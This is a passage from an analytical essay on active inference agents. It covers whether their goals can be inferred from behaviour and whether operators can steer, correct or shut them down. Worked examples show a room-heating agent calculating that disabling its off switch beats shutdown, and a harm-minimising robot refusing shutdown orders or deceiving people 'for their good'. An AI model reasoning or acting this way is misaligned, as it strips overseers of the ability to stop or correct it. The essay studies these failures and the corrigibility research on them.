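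Shafiei and colleagues use a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the curved function with a straight-line approximation and moves towards the best point under that approximation. They state that the search converges to a solution, but their proof sketch shows only that it ends where no small change to T makes things worse for the agent. The lower peak also meets this condition, and if the search stops there, the agent underestimates how badly its plan fits the goal.

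The agent also judges each action against a different goal, the preference that the action fits worst. For a heater that always works, that preference is 0.6, and the risk is 0.511. For the less reliable heater, it is 0.957, and the risk is only 0.16. If nothing else affects the choice, the agent therefore still favours the less reliable heater. Planning for the worst goal has not removed the matching behaviour described earlier, even though every preference in the set favours a warm room.

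They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. The reference distribution was centred on the upright position, and the radius increased with the pendulum's speed and with the force the agent applied. Across 100 simulations, the agent on average brought the pendulum upright and kept it there.

This was an easy test. The motor could produce a torque of 3 newton metres, while gravity never exerted more than about 2.5, so the agent could push the pendulum straight up without swinging it back and forth. The test included no ordinary agent for comparison. The cost function also penalised any departure from the upright position, so the agent had a second statement of the goal, which was not in doubt.

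## Whether the agent's goals can be read from its behaviour

People who deal with an agent may have to work out its goal from what it does. Supporters of active inference say that nobody needs to guess, since the agent's goal is written explicitly in its model. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues argue that users can write an agent's goals into its world model, and that every difference in behaviour between agents comes from a difference between their models. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) add that an observer can trace each action back through the policy scores to the agent's beliefs and preferences.

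How far this is true depends on where the model came from. People may have written it and built the agent to run on it, or a researcher may have fitted it afterwards to the behaviour of an animal, a driver or a neural network.

### Agents whose model people wrote

If the room agent keeps turning on a heater, anyone with access to its model can find out why. The preference distribution gives warm a probability of 0.99, and the transition probabilities contain the agent's estimate of how well each heater works. A neural network that maps readings directly to actions has no such tables.

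But as the two heaters showed, an observer needs more than the model to predict what the agent will do. They also need to know the decision rule, the precision and the version of expected free energy. A designer knows all of these, so this is only a small correction to the claim. A bigger difficulty is that if the agent learned its states itself, nobody may know what they mean.

Wilson and colleagues also claim that odd behaviour in such an agent never comes from its decision mechanism, only from its beliefs, preferences or modelling assumptions. This is true of an ideal agent, but an agent that saves computation by dropping a good plan too early will behave oddly even if its beliefs and preferences are sound. Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, raise the same problem for psychiatry by asking whether unusual behaviour comes from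 an unusual model or from "broken" inference. They suggest dementia and drug-induced psychosis as likely examples of broken inference. Friston is an author of both papers.

Wilson and colleagues illustrate their approach with a small T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and a cue shows which is which. They measure the agent's "empowerment", how much control it believes it has over its next observation. Empowerment is 1 bit before the first move, because the agent can tell apart only two options, visiting the cue or entering an arm. It falls to 0 in either arm, because the agent can't leave. After the cue it rises to 1.58 bits, because all three actions then have different predicted results.

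The agent's beliefs in the example are set by hand, so it shows what can be calculated from a known model, not how to recover a model from behaviour. Empowerment also depends on how the designer describes the observations. In the pymdp version of the maze, the observations include the agent's position, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the first move.

### Models fitted afterwards

Researchers who fit a model to existing behaviour often appeal to the complete class theorem, which goes back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1947. As stated in *What is value*, a paper on active inference and reward, the theorem is that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The paper adds that more than one pair may fit the same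 rule.

Other papers state the theorem more strongly. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) and *Computational psychiatry*, for any behaviour and any preferences, some priors make the behaviour optimal. Suppose an agent that prefers warmth opens a window, which cools the room in any weather. No belief about the weather makes this optimal, so an observer can explain it only by supposing that the agent is wrong about what opening a window does. The stronger version therefore holds only if "priors" include beliefs about the effects of actions, and then almost any mistake can be explained as a reasonable choice.

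*Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that the theorem could seem to allow "just so" stories, but argues that it also lets psychiatrists describe a patient by their prior beliefs. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* explains how a researcher specifies the model that a person supposedly uses for a task, then estimates the person's preferences and other settings from their choices. The paper says that specifying the model is probably the most important step. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* says that the question of whether such a description fits what happens inside the system "cannot be answered".

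Some researchers extend the description to artificial systems. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that a class of neural networks implicitly performs active inference, because their cost function equals variational free energy under some model. Da Costa and colleagues similarly claim that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with "implicit" models. But nobody wrote those implicit models down, so describing an agent this way doesn't make it more transparent.

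### Two agents with the same choices

Suppose an agent decides whether to turn on a heater, and we count only pragmatic value. Let d be how much the agent thinks the heater raises the probability of a warm room, and let λ be its preference log-odds, ln(C(warm) / C(cold)). Then

log-odds of choosing the heater = γ × d × λ

With γ = 1, an agent that estimates d at 0.5 and has λ = 2 chooses the heater with probability 0.73, and so does an agent that estimates d at 0.25 and has λ = 4. The first agent expects the heater to help more but cares less about warmth. As long as neither agent's beliefs change, an observer cannot tell which is which from their choices, however many the observer sees.

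Now suppose both agents learn that the heater always works and that the room is always cold without it, so d = 1. The first agent chooses the heater with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.98.

Including the entropy part of risk doesn't remove the problem. If both agents expect a cold room without the heater, the first now chooses the heater with probability 0.84 before learning that it always works. The second agent chooses it with the same probability if its λ is 4.52 instead of 4.

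### How far beliefs and preferences can be exchanged

Rosas and colleagues show that this kind of exchange is possible for any agent that maximises expected reward. Such an agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its reward and adds up the products. An observer can therefore move part of the reward u into the probability p without changing which plan comes out best:

p′ = p × g(u) / (the sum of p × g(u) over all outcomes)

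u′ = u / g(u)

Here g(u) = α + βu, which must be positive for every outcome. A plan with expected reward E then has a new expected reward E / (α + βE). When α is positive, this increases with E, so the plans keep their order.

For example, let warm have a reward of 1 and cold a reward of 0, with α = β = 1. A heater warms the room 80% of the time and a stove 70% of the time. After the exchange, the agent's model gives the heater an 89% chance of warming the room and the stove an 82% chance, but the reward for warmth is 0.5. The heater's expected reward is 0.444 and the stove's is 0.412, so the agent still chooses the heater. This choice fits either an agent with accurate beliefs and a reward of 1 for warmth, or one with optimistic beliefs and a reward of 0.5.

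The exchange preserves the order of the plans but not the gaps between them. If an agent samples its actions from a softmax, its behaviour gives some information about those gaps. With two plans, a higher γ could hide the change, but with three or more, the gaps generally change by different proportions, so adjusting γ would not hide it. The entropy and ambiguity terms of expected free energy are also not products of a probability and a reward, so the exchange does not apply to them exactly. A researcher could use these differences to rule out some explanations, but only if they knew the agent's exact formula.

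### Goals that fit anything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what an observer could conclude from complete knowledge of a system's behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. They treat a goal as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. For every system, some combination of beliefs and goal makes its behaviour optimal. If the system is deterministic, some combination makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The observer can construct such a combination by assuming the system believes that any other action would make success impossible. For example, the observer would assume that a thermostat that switches on at 19° believes that switching on at 20° would make its goal impossible to achieve.

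McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such an explanation useful, but its existence means that we can't prove from behaviour alone that a system is an agent. Their framework does not yet include a criterion for judging which explanations are better, and they suspect that one would involve limits on memory and computation.

Even a sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour can give a wrong picture of what the agent believes. In one example, an agent needs only one success and has a 90% chance of getting it at the first step, but it can't tell whether it succeeded. If it did, action A would bring a second success, and if it didn't, only action B can bring the first. The agent always chooses B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. An observer might conclude that the agent thinks it has failed, although the probability of failure is only 10%.

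Looking inside a system can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. McGregor and colleagues note that related tests of internal states still allow more than one interpretation.

All these explanations assume that the system acts optimally, at least within its limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They explain behaviour using a reward and a planner, where the planner turns the reward into actions and contains all the agent's biases. If any planner is allowed, any reward is consistent with any behaviour.

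Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour isn't enough to identify their goals. Someone who turns on the heater may want warmth and plan well, or may want cold and always choose the plan that serves this goal worst. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the reward and the planner. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

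In the heater formula, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal changes the signs of both γ and λ. The product of the two stays the same whatever the agent believes about the heater, so watching the agent in other environments would not reveal the reversal. Active inference rules it out by assuming that γ is positive, which means that the agent favours plans with good scores. This assumption is safe for an agent built to work that way. For any other system, it is what they call a normative assumption, which the observer has to add to the data.

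### Recovering the rovers' costs

Researchers can still recover much of what drives an agent if they know enough about the rest of it. Shafiei and colleagues did this for the DR-FREE rovers from the previous section, which choose their actions from a softmax over costs. The researchers described the unknown cost with 16 known features φ, each with a weight w, and searched for the weights that made the recorded movements most probable. For each recorded action a in state s, this means making the following expression as small as possible:

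−Σ w φ(s, a) + ln(the sum of T(a′ | s) exp(Σ w φ(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

The first part is linear in the weights and the second is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

Shafiei and colleagues describe the recovered cost map as strikingly similar to the one they had given the rovers. When they ran robots on the recovered cost, the robots again completed their task. An existing method based on maximum entropy did not produce a reasonable estimate after many attempts. However, that method had a coarser description of the problem, because they had to divide the arena into a 50-by-50 grid and the possible speeds into a 5-by-5 grid to use it.

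The new method takes as given the softmax form of the policy, the features, the reference distribution for actions and the rover's trained model. The trained model contains the rover's beliefs about how it moves, so the researchers needed to infer only the cost. In the heater example, the same kind of fit gives λ = 2 if the researcher assumes d = 0.5, and λ = 4 if the researcher assumes d = 0.25. Both values fit the choices perfectly, and each is the only one that does so for its assumed d, but at most one is right.

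The recovered cost is also the sum of an action's cost, the radius of the model uncertainty set and the worst-case average, so it cannot show whether a rover avoids an action because its model predicts a collision or because the model is uncertain. The robots that ran on the recovered cost did not need this distinction, because their policy uses only the sum, but it would be needed to predict the effect of a smaller radius.

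*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates an expert's reward and the expert's model of the environment together. This requires first assuming how accurate the expert's model is. The estimated policy was robust when the expert's model was assumed to be highly accurate.

### Human drivers

Researchers cannot observe a human driver's model directly, so they have to infer both beliefs and preferences. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) describes an agent that learned from data how people follow the car in front. The paper compares it with rule-based models and with purely data-driven ones, which it describes as too complex to interpret. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models what drivers do when a crash suddenly becomes likely, including which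 manoeuvre they choose, when they react and how often they collide. The model includes mechanisms from psychology, such as judging an approaching object by how fast it seems to grow. The paper tests the model in three very different scenarios.

A driver who follows closely may underestimate the danger or may mind it less. A model with the wrong explanation could fit ordinary car-following well and still be wrong about what the driver does after seeing a crash ahead. Correct predictions in several scenarios are therefore stronger evidence for a model, although drivers may still not think in the way it describes.

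People face the same uncertainty when they explain each other's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants explained the actions of an agent whose preferences and knowledge they did not know. Both the participants and the paper's model favoured preferences and false beliefs over inconsistency across time as explanations.

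### What an observer can predict

An observer can predict the agent's choices without separating its beliefs from its preferences, as long as both stay the same. The heater agent will keep choosing the heater 73% of the time, whichever explanation is right. The prediction can fail once the agent learns something new, and fitting the old choices more closely will not prevent that.

The old choices do limit how often the agent could choose the heater after learning that it always works. Suppose the observer knows that γ = 1 and that the agent counts only pragmatic value. Then d × λ = 1. If the agent thinks the heater warms the room, λ must be at least 1, because d can't be larger than 1. So after learning the truth, the agent will choose the heater at least 73% of the time. But if the agent wants a cold room and wrongly thinks the heater cools it, it will choose the heater at most 27% of the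 time after learning the truth. The observer can therefore rule out only rates between 27% and 73%.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives general bounds on what anyone can predict about an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that behaviour follows a world model. Preferences about outcomes that never came up are even harder to infer. If no option ever carried a risk of fire, the agent's choices are consistent with any preference about fires.

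### Separating belief from preference

An observer can learn more by changing either the agent's beliefs or its preferences while keeping the other fixed. The four agents in the table all choose the heater with probability 0.73 at first. The last agent has the reversed planner, with γ = −1.

| Agent | After learning that the heater always works | After someone sets λ to 2 instead |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5, λ = 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
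| d = 0.25, λ = 4 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Thinks the heater cools the room: d = −0.5, λ = −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Reversed planner: d = 0.5, λ = −2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The two interventions together identify all four agents, but neither does so alone. The first, repairing the heater, requires an agent that learns from evidence, because it has to notice that the heater now works. Once it has noticed, telling the first two agents apart with odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 25 to 40 choices. The second intervention requires access to the agent's preferences, which a designer usually has but an outside observer doesn't.

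Work on inverse reinforcement learning supports the use of varied tests. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can freely change how actions affect the environment can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, in a small number of experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents that choose somewhat randomly, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. These methods generally assume that the agent knows how each environment works, so an experimenter has to give it time to learn. They also need a correct account of how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far an agent can depart from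 the standard accounts before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

Another option is to ask the agent. In a navigation task in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers could infer an agent's motivation from its actions almost perfectly, but its "belief system" less than half the time. A belief system here is closer to a general outlook than to an estimate of how well a heater works. The paper suggests asking agents to justify their choices or respond to hypothetical cases. But their answers are also behaviour, so an agent with a preference about what people think of it might misreport its beliefs.

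## Whether people can steer, correct or stop such an agent

An operator with access to an agent's model can read and edit the agent's goal directly, rather than infer it from behaviour. The operator can also change the precision of the agent's choices, the policies it may consider and the rest of its model. Stopping the agent can be harder, because an agent that foresees its shutdown may have a reason to prevent it.

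### What an operator can change

The table shows how often the room agent picks each option after a single change. At the start it has a preference of 0.99 for a warm room and samples its actions with γ = 1.

| Change | Reliable heater | Faulty heater | Both heaters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Preference for warm: 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Precision γ: 10 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
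| Precision γ: 0.1 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| No faulty heater on the list of policies | 99% | – | 1% |
| Model in which the reliable heater always fails | 1% | 97% | 1% |

A changed preference takes effect at the agent's next decision, without retraining, because its knowledge of the heaters stays valid. If the agent also learns its preferences, however, the new preference may drift.

If an operator lowers the precision to make the agent less determined, the agent becomes more erratic instead. It still prefers a warm room, but it leaves the heaters off a quarter of the time. Precision has no effect on an agent that always takes the best-scoring action.

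Removing a policy is the strictest of these changes, but the agent can still reach the same result through a different action. If the operator takes the faulty heater off the list because it sometimes leaves the room cold, the agent may still use another device that fails just as often.

People can steer the agent by changing its model to give it a false belief. The belief may last, because an agent that thinks a heater is useless has little reason to try it. But the agent will also use that belief in every other plan that involves the heater.

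An operator can also limit outcomes directly. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) describes agents that must keep the probability of breaking a limit below a chosen value. Suppose the operator requires the chance of a cold room to stay below 10%. An agent with a preference of 0.8 for warm would normally choose the faulty heater, but its model predicts a cold room 20% of the time, so the constraint rules that heater out. The constraint relies on the model's predictions, so it would allow the heater if the model wrongly gave it a 5% failure rate.

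### The off switch in the room

Suppose the preference for "high" is 0.9, and the agent's model predicts that once it is off, it will get only "low" readings. Each step of shutdown then has a risk of −ln 0.1, or 2.303, and no ambiguity. The reliable heater scores 0.325. If the agent expects someone to press its off switch after the present step, it can compare two plans for this step and the next ten:

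- Heat the room now, then stay off for ten steps: 0.325 + 10 × 2.303 = 23.4
- Disable the switch now, which leaves the room cold for one step, then heat it for ten steps: 1.863 + 10 × 0.325 = 5.1

The agent disables the off switch even though its preferences don't include survival. It does this because its model contains the switch, the effect of pressing it and a way to disable it, and it would have no incentive to do so if the model lacked any of these. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning agents behave as if they will always act optimally in the future, so they ignore the chance that someone will change or interrupt them.

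When shutdown is uncertain, a sophisticated planner has a stronger reason to resist it than a standard planner, which plans less well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone presses the switch after the first step. A standard planner scores fixed sequences of actions, so it predicts "high" with probability 0.81 instead of 0.9 at each later step. That is still close to the preference, so the score worsens only from 0.325 to 0.329 per step, and the plan would have to cover about 375 steps before disabling the switch was worth one cold step. A sophisticated planner scores the future with a press separately from the future without one. Leaving the switch alone then worsens its score by about 0.2 nats per step, so a plan of nine steps is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile.

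### Preferences that allow shutdown

A designer can add a third reading, "off", which the agent receives when it is off, and assign that reading its own probability in the agent's preferences. The table splits the remaining probability nine to one between "high" and "low".

| Preferences | Score per step when off | Score per step when heating | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for "high" | 2.303 | 0.325 | Avoids shutdown |
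| 0.99 for a warm room | 4.605 | 0.335 | Avoids shutdown |
| 0.2 for "off" | 1.609 | 0.548 | Avoids shutdown |
| 0.42 for "off" | 0.87 | 0.87 | Indifferent |
| 0.6 for "off" | 0.511 | 1.241 | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 for "high", but no score after shutdown | 0 | 0.325 | Switches itself off |

Defining the goal as a warm room rather than a warm thermometer reading helped against sensor tampering, but it makes the agent avoid shutdown more strongly, because the room goes cold when the agent is off. The last row shows the result of an easy programming mistake. If the planner stops adding up scores once the agent is off, shutting down sooner gives a lower total, which the planner ranks as better.

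Even an agent that is indifferent between certainly being on and certainly being off isn't safe, because the risk term is lowest when a plan's predicted outcomes match the whole preference distribution. A plan that gives the agent an even chance of being off scores 0.18, compared with 0.87 for either certain outcome (lower is better), so the agent has a reason to leave its shutdown to chance.

A preference for an intact switch works better. If this preference is above about 0.88, a disabled switch is worse for the agent at every step than shutdown would be, so the agent leaves the switch alone however far ahead it plans. But the agent could still talk the operator out of pressing the switch, which this preference doesn't penalise.

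*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes the usual argument that almost any agent will seek to survive because survival helps with almost any goal. It argues that an agent has a set of goals, and that something that helps with one goal may not help with the set as a whole. The room example also supports this objection, because the agent resists shutdown if it wants only "high" readings, but not if it also wants a working switch.

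It is harder to design one goal that prevents every form of resistance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward whose discounted total an agent maximises can meet all of five standard criteria for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown) in every environment of a certain class. The proof doesn't apply directly to expected free energy, which isn't a discounted reward, but expected free energy also reduces every plan to one number. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. This remedy isn't available for a standard active inference agent, which can always compare two plans by their scores and so can't lack a preference in this way.

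Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. A weak system couldn't reach its off switch and would do its assigned work instead, while a system powerful enough to be dangerous would switch itself off. Conitzer warns that such a system must not reach its goal by destroying everything around it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another failure, in which training rewards the steps towards shutdown and the agent stays on to keep collecting those rewards. The intermediate goals that Torresan and colleagues used would avoid this, because each applies to one fixed time step, so the agent can't gain from it twice.

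A simpler way to turn off the standard planner is to lower its preference for "high" to 0.1 before pressing the switch. The planner has no reason to resist this change, because its model has no variable for its preferences. After the change, being off would score 0.105 and heating 2.083, where lower is better, so the agent would have no reason to interfere with the switch. This stops working if the agent learns to predict such edits.

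### When the model of shutdown is wrong

An agent may accept shutdown only because it is mistaken about what follows. Suppose the room agent believes that someone else runs the heating while it is off. Its belief is as strong as if it remembered ten cases, nine "high" and one "low", so shutdown scores 0.325, the same as heating. But the room goes cold every time, and the agent reads the temperature log when it restarts. After five shutdowns, its estimated probability of "high" has fallen to 0.6 and the score of shutdown has risen to 0.98. Accepting one cold step to disable the switch is now worthwhile if it prevents three steps of shutdown, although an operator who tested the agent early would have found it easy to stop.

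The agent can also be wrong about whether anyone has pressed the switch. Suppose it prefers to be off after a press, but detects presses through a signal that arrives after 90% of them and also, by mistake, in 1% of steps without one. If people press the switch in one step out of a hundred, a signal means a real press only 48% of the time. If they press it in one step out of a thousand, the figure is 8%. With the rarer presses, an agent with an accurate model will treat a signal as a probable false alarm, even when someone has pressed the switch. A switch that cuts the power avoids this problem because it works whether or not the agent infers that it was pressed.

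### Uncertainty about what people want

So far the agent has been certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

For example, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to an action being worth 2 to the person and 0.3 to it being worth −3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a rational person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good.

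The robot's incentive to wait for the person's decision depends on how sure it is that the action is good and how often the person is wrong. If the person makes the wrong choice more than 39% of the time, the robot does better to act at once. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also show that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

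An ordinary active inference agent has no such incentive, because it treats C as known. To create one, the designer would have to make the person's wishes a hidden state and the person's decision an observation that reveals them. Epistemic value would then strengthen the incentive, since in the example a rational person's decision gives 0.61 nats of information. But any other source of the same information would have the same epistemic value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what the person wants and only then decide what to do.

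The result also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the user knows which version it runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

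| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average payoff is 1.75. A perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user therefore sometimes bypasses the switch. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer even less often. But if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision.

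### When the model of human wishes is wrong

An off switch is meant to help when something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the agent's model of what humans want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this with an agent of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, which learns a person's goals by working with them (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL). In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, so the agent calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ, but it would prefer the risky action and disobey an order to shut down whichever value θ had. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses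 50, and no strategy gives the human a positive result on average.

A hard-coded switch that makes the agent shut down on command, whatever it believes, helps because the human can order the safe action and then shutdown, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route.

Carey then tries two repairs. If the agent gets a large reward for shutting down, it also shuts down when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing. If the agent values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on, the human can shut it down as long as avoiding the switch would leave the agent worse off. But the agent will avoid the switch if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as reusable parts. The indifferent room agent would behave the same way.

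Indifference also gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. In a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a physical process was going to disable an agent's button at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 for a small loss of utility. The indifferent agent didn't, because it planned as if nobody would ever press the button. Adding a term to its goal gave it a reason to protect the button.

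*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a stricter property, shutdown instructability, and proves that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. Designers can check an agent against this definition, but an agent with a wrong model of people may not satisfy it.

### A formal version of Asimov's laws

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues propose an agent that serves people's preferences. Such an agent needs a measure of how well those people are doing. The paper defines a person's well-being as the log-probability of their experiences under their own model, and harm as the negative of that log-probability, which is called surprise.

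This definition gives bad results for people who have adapted to bad conditions. Someone who expects a warm room with probability 0.9 suffers 2.303 nats of harm in a cold room and 0.105 in a warm one. Someone who has lived with broken heating and now expects warmth with probability 0.16 suffers 0.174 in a cold room and 1.833 in a warm one. An agent that minimised harm would keep the second person's room cold. It could also reduce harm by lowering people's expectations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting them or by shaping what they want.

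Da Costa and colleagues use the definition to sketch the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Their version is an expected free energy whose only variable is harm to a person, with a preference distribution that favours low harm. They suggest, for example, that the preference could fall exponentially as harm rises.

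The risk term is lowest when outcomes match the preferred distribution, and this undermines this version too. Suppose harm has four levels, from 0 to 3, and each level is e times less preferred than the one below it. The preferred probability of no harm is then 0.644. A plan that certainly causes no harm has a risk of 0.440, while a plan that harms the person 36% of the time, with the levels of harm in the preferred proportions, has a risk of zero. If both plans have the same ambiguity, the robot chooses the harmful one. A steeper preference lowers the target rate of harm, but never to zero. The paper's claim that the risk term makes agents cautious fails here for the same reason as it did with the faulty heater.

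The Second Law requires obedience unless it conflicts with the First, and the Third requires self-protection unless it conflicts with either. Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn both laws, because disobedience surprises people and a robot that no longer exists can't prevent harm. But the same reasoning can lead the robot to refuse to shut down. Suppose the occupant expects warmth with probability 0.9 and obedience with probability 0.99. Ignoring an order to shut down causes 4.6 nats of harm once, while a cold room causes 2.2 nats of extra harm at every step. If shutting down would leave the room cold for ten steps, a robot that adds up harm over those steps refuses the order.

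The paper concedes that such agents would disobey explicit orders if doing so made people better off, and might deceive people for their own good. It therefore suggests limiting what the agents can do until they understand people well enough. Another danger is that the robot learns to value self-protection for its own sake and keeps protecting itself after it has stopped being useful.

Nobody has built this system. Da Costa and colleagues call the proposal conceptual because it needs agents that can learn the structure of other agents' models. AXIOM, which they cite as evidence that their ideas are practical, learns the structure of arcade games but not of anyone's preferences.

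Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did build a small part of it. Their agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's move and scores its own with

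G = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(partner)

where λ is how much it cares about the partner's result. Predicting the partner better did not produce cooperation when λ was zero. When both agents had a high enough λ, they kept cooperating, but when only one did, the other exploited it.

An agent that plans only one round ahead cooperates if λ is greater than (1 + q)/5, where q is the probability that its partner cooperates. With λ = 0.3, it cooperates with a partner who always defects but defects against one who always cooperates. This is because the defector gains more from its help. Planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with partners who returned favours.

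This supports Da Costa and colleagues' warning that understanding others doesn't make an agent kind. It is weaker evidence about active inference, because the agents computed payoffs directly and their preference distributions did not determine their actions. The designers also set λ by hand.

### Preferences in plain language

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes writing all four parts of the model as sentences, which a large language model would read and revise. A transition might be written as a short causal story, and a preference as a value statement. Agents would form a hierarchy with people at the top, preferences would be passed down from them, and the designers would include safety constraints that no agent could change.

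People could read such a model more easily than a table of numbers, which matters most in large systems. But the wording can leave it unclear what a preference means. One of Wen's examples asks for simple solutions "with 95% confidence". An agent could treat the 95% as a strength of desire or as a target frequency, and these lead to different behaviour, as in the example of the two heaters. Wen also has the language model judge each plan using two versions of expected free energy and continue until the judgements agree. The versions are mathematically equal, so the check can catch errors in reasoning but not a badly chosen preference.

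Wen argues that the drive to minimise surprise makes agents responsive to correction. The room agent is a counterexample, because shutdown is the surprising outcome for it. Wen also predicts that agents in the framework will develop self-preservation, and tells researchers to watch for survival strategies among obsolete agents. Wen proposes two safeguards: agents must state such aims in plain language, and people can audit their records. Wen acknowledges that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with its behaviour.

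The paper reports no experiments. It proposes adding measures of corrigibility and preference drift to ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and calls its predictions hypothetical.

### Leventov on convergence and shared models

Roman Leventov, who writes about active inference and AI safety, has argued that expected free energy formalises instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. An agent can keep lowering its expected free energy throughout its life by getting better at planning and carrying out its plans, whatever its preferences are.

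The room example supports part of this. An agent with no preference between readings would rather run the faulty heater than be off because staying on gives it something to learn, which is also why it left its thermometer uncovered. Curiosity is a reason to survive that doesn't depend on the goal, but a goal can outweigh it. Once the preference for "high" falls below about 0.44, shutdown has the best score. Minimising expected free energy leads to survival under some preferences and not others, so it can't be the same as instrumental convergence. The formula is still useful for working out which preferences lead to survival.

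In the essay *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Leventov argues that aligning world models matters more than aligning goals. An active inference agent constantly revises its plans, so its intermediate goals are only tentative predictions. If people and AI systems shared the same science, facts and methods of reasoning, including ethical reasoning, they should arrive at the same plans. Without this shared basis, Leventov thinks that asking an AI to make people happy is risky, because it may understand happiness differently.

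The agent that mistook a lamp for a heater supports the last point, since its goal was exactly what the designer intended but its model was wrong. But two agents can agree on every fact about a room while one prefers it warm and the other cold, so Leventov's claim is false if the shared model leaves out C, the agent's preferences. If the model includes C, the claim is true only because sharing a model then already means sharing goals.

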